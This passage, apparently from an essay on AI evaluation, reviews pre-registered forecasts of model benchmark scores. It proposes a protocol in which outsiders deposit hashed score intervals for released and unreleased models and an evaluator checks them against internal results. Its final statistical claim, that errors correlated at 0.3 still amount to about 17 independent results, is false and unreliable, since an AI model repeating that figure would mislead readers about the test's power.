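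### Forecasts registered before disclosure

None of these corrections shows whether intervals for unreleased models work. The most direct test is to record the intervals before a developer reveals the scores. Several existing forecasts use part of this design.

| Forecast | Recorded before the result? | Gave intervals? | Covered unreleased models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming results | Yes | No | Yes, but by the developer |
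| Ruan and colleagues' curves for later models | Yes | No | No |
| Ajeya Cotra's forecast of METR's longest time horizon | Yes | Yes | Only if METR published a result |

Ruan and colleagues published their curves in May 2024 and committed to checking them four months later. By September, they had tested the curves on 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and they report that the predictions were accurate. But the curves predict a model's scores on harder tasks from its scores on standard benchmarks, so an outsider could not use them for a model with no published scores.

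Anthropic's own forecasts of a future model were among the data it gave METR, but the public has no record of how accurate they were. No published test appears to combine outsiders' intervals, a deposit before disclosure and a check against internal scores. An evaluator with METR's kind of access could run one:

1. The evaluator and the developer agree on a rule for which models count, such as every model that finishes training above a certain amount of computing power. The rule must include models that the developer later shelves.
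2. They fix the benchmarks, the number of attempts and the software around the model.
3. Forecasters submit 50% and 90% intervals and publish a digital fingerprint of the file, which would no longer match if anyone changed a number.
4. The evaluator runs the benchmarks or checks the developer's records.
5. The evaluator publishes the coverage and average interval score, separately for released and unreleased models and for familiar and new recipes.

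The developer would not have to disclose individual scores, since the totals reveal little about any one model. The evaluator should score the developer's own forecasts separately. Developers know the recipe and the pilot results, so their success would not show that outsiders can do the same.

The test would need a fair number of models. Suppose a method passes if at least 25 of 30 intervals contain the true score. If the results are independent, a method with true coverage of 90% passes 93% of the time, and one with 70% passes only 8% of the time. Anthropic had three unreleased models between July and October 2026. At that rate, one company would supply 30 models in a little over three years, but the forecast errors for those models would be correlated. If every pair of errors had a correlation of 0.3, the coverage results could never count as more than about 17 independent ones, however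 long the test ran. The evaluator would therefore need models from several developers.
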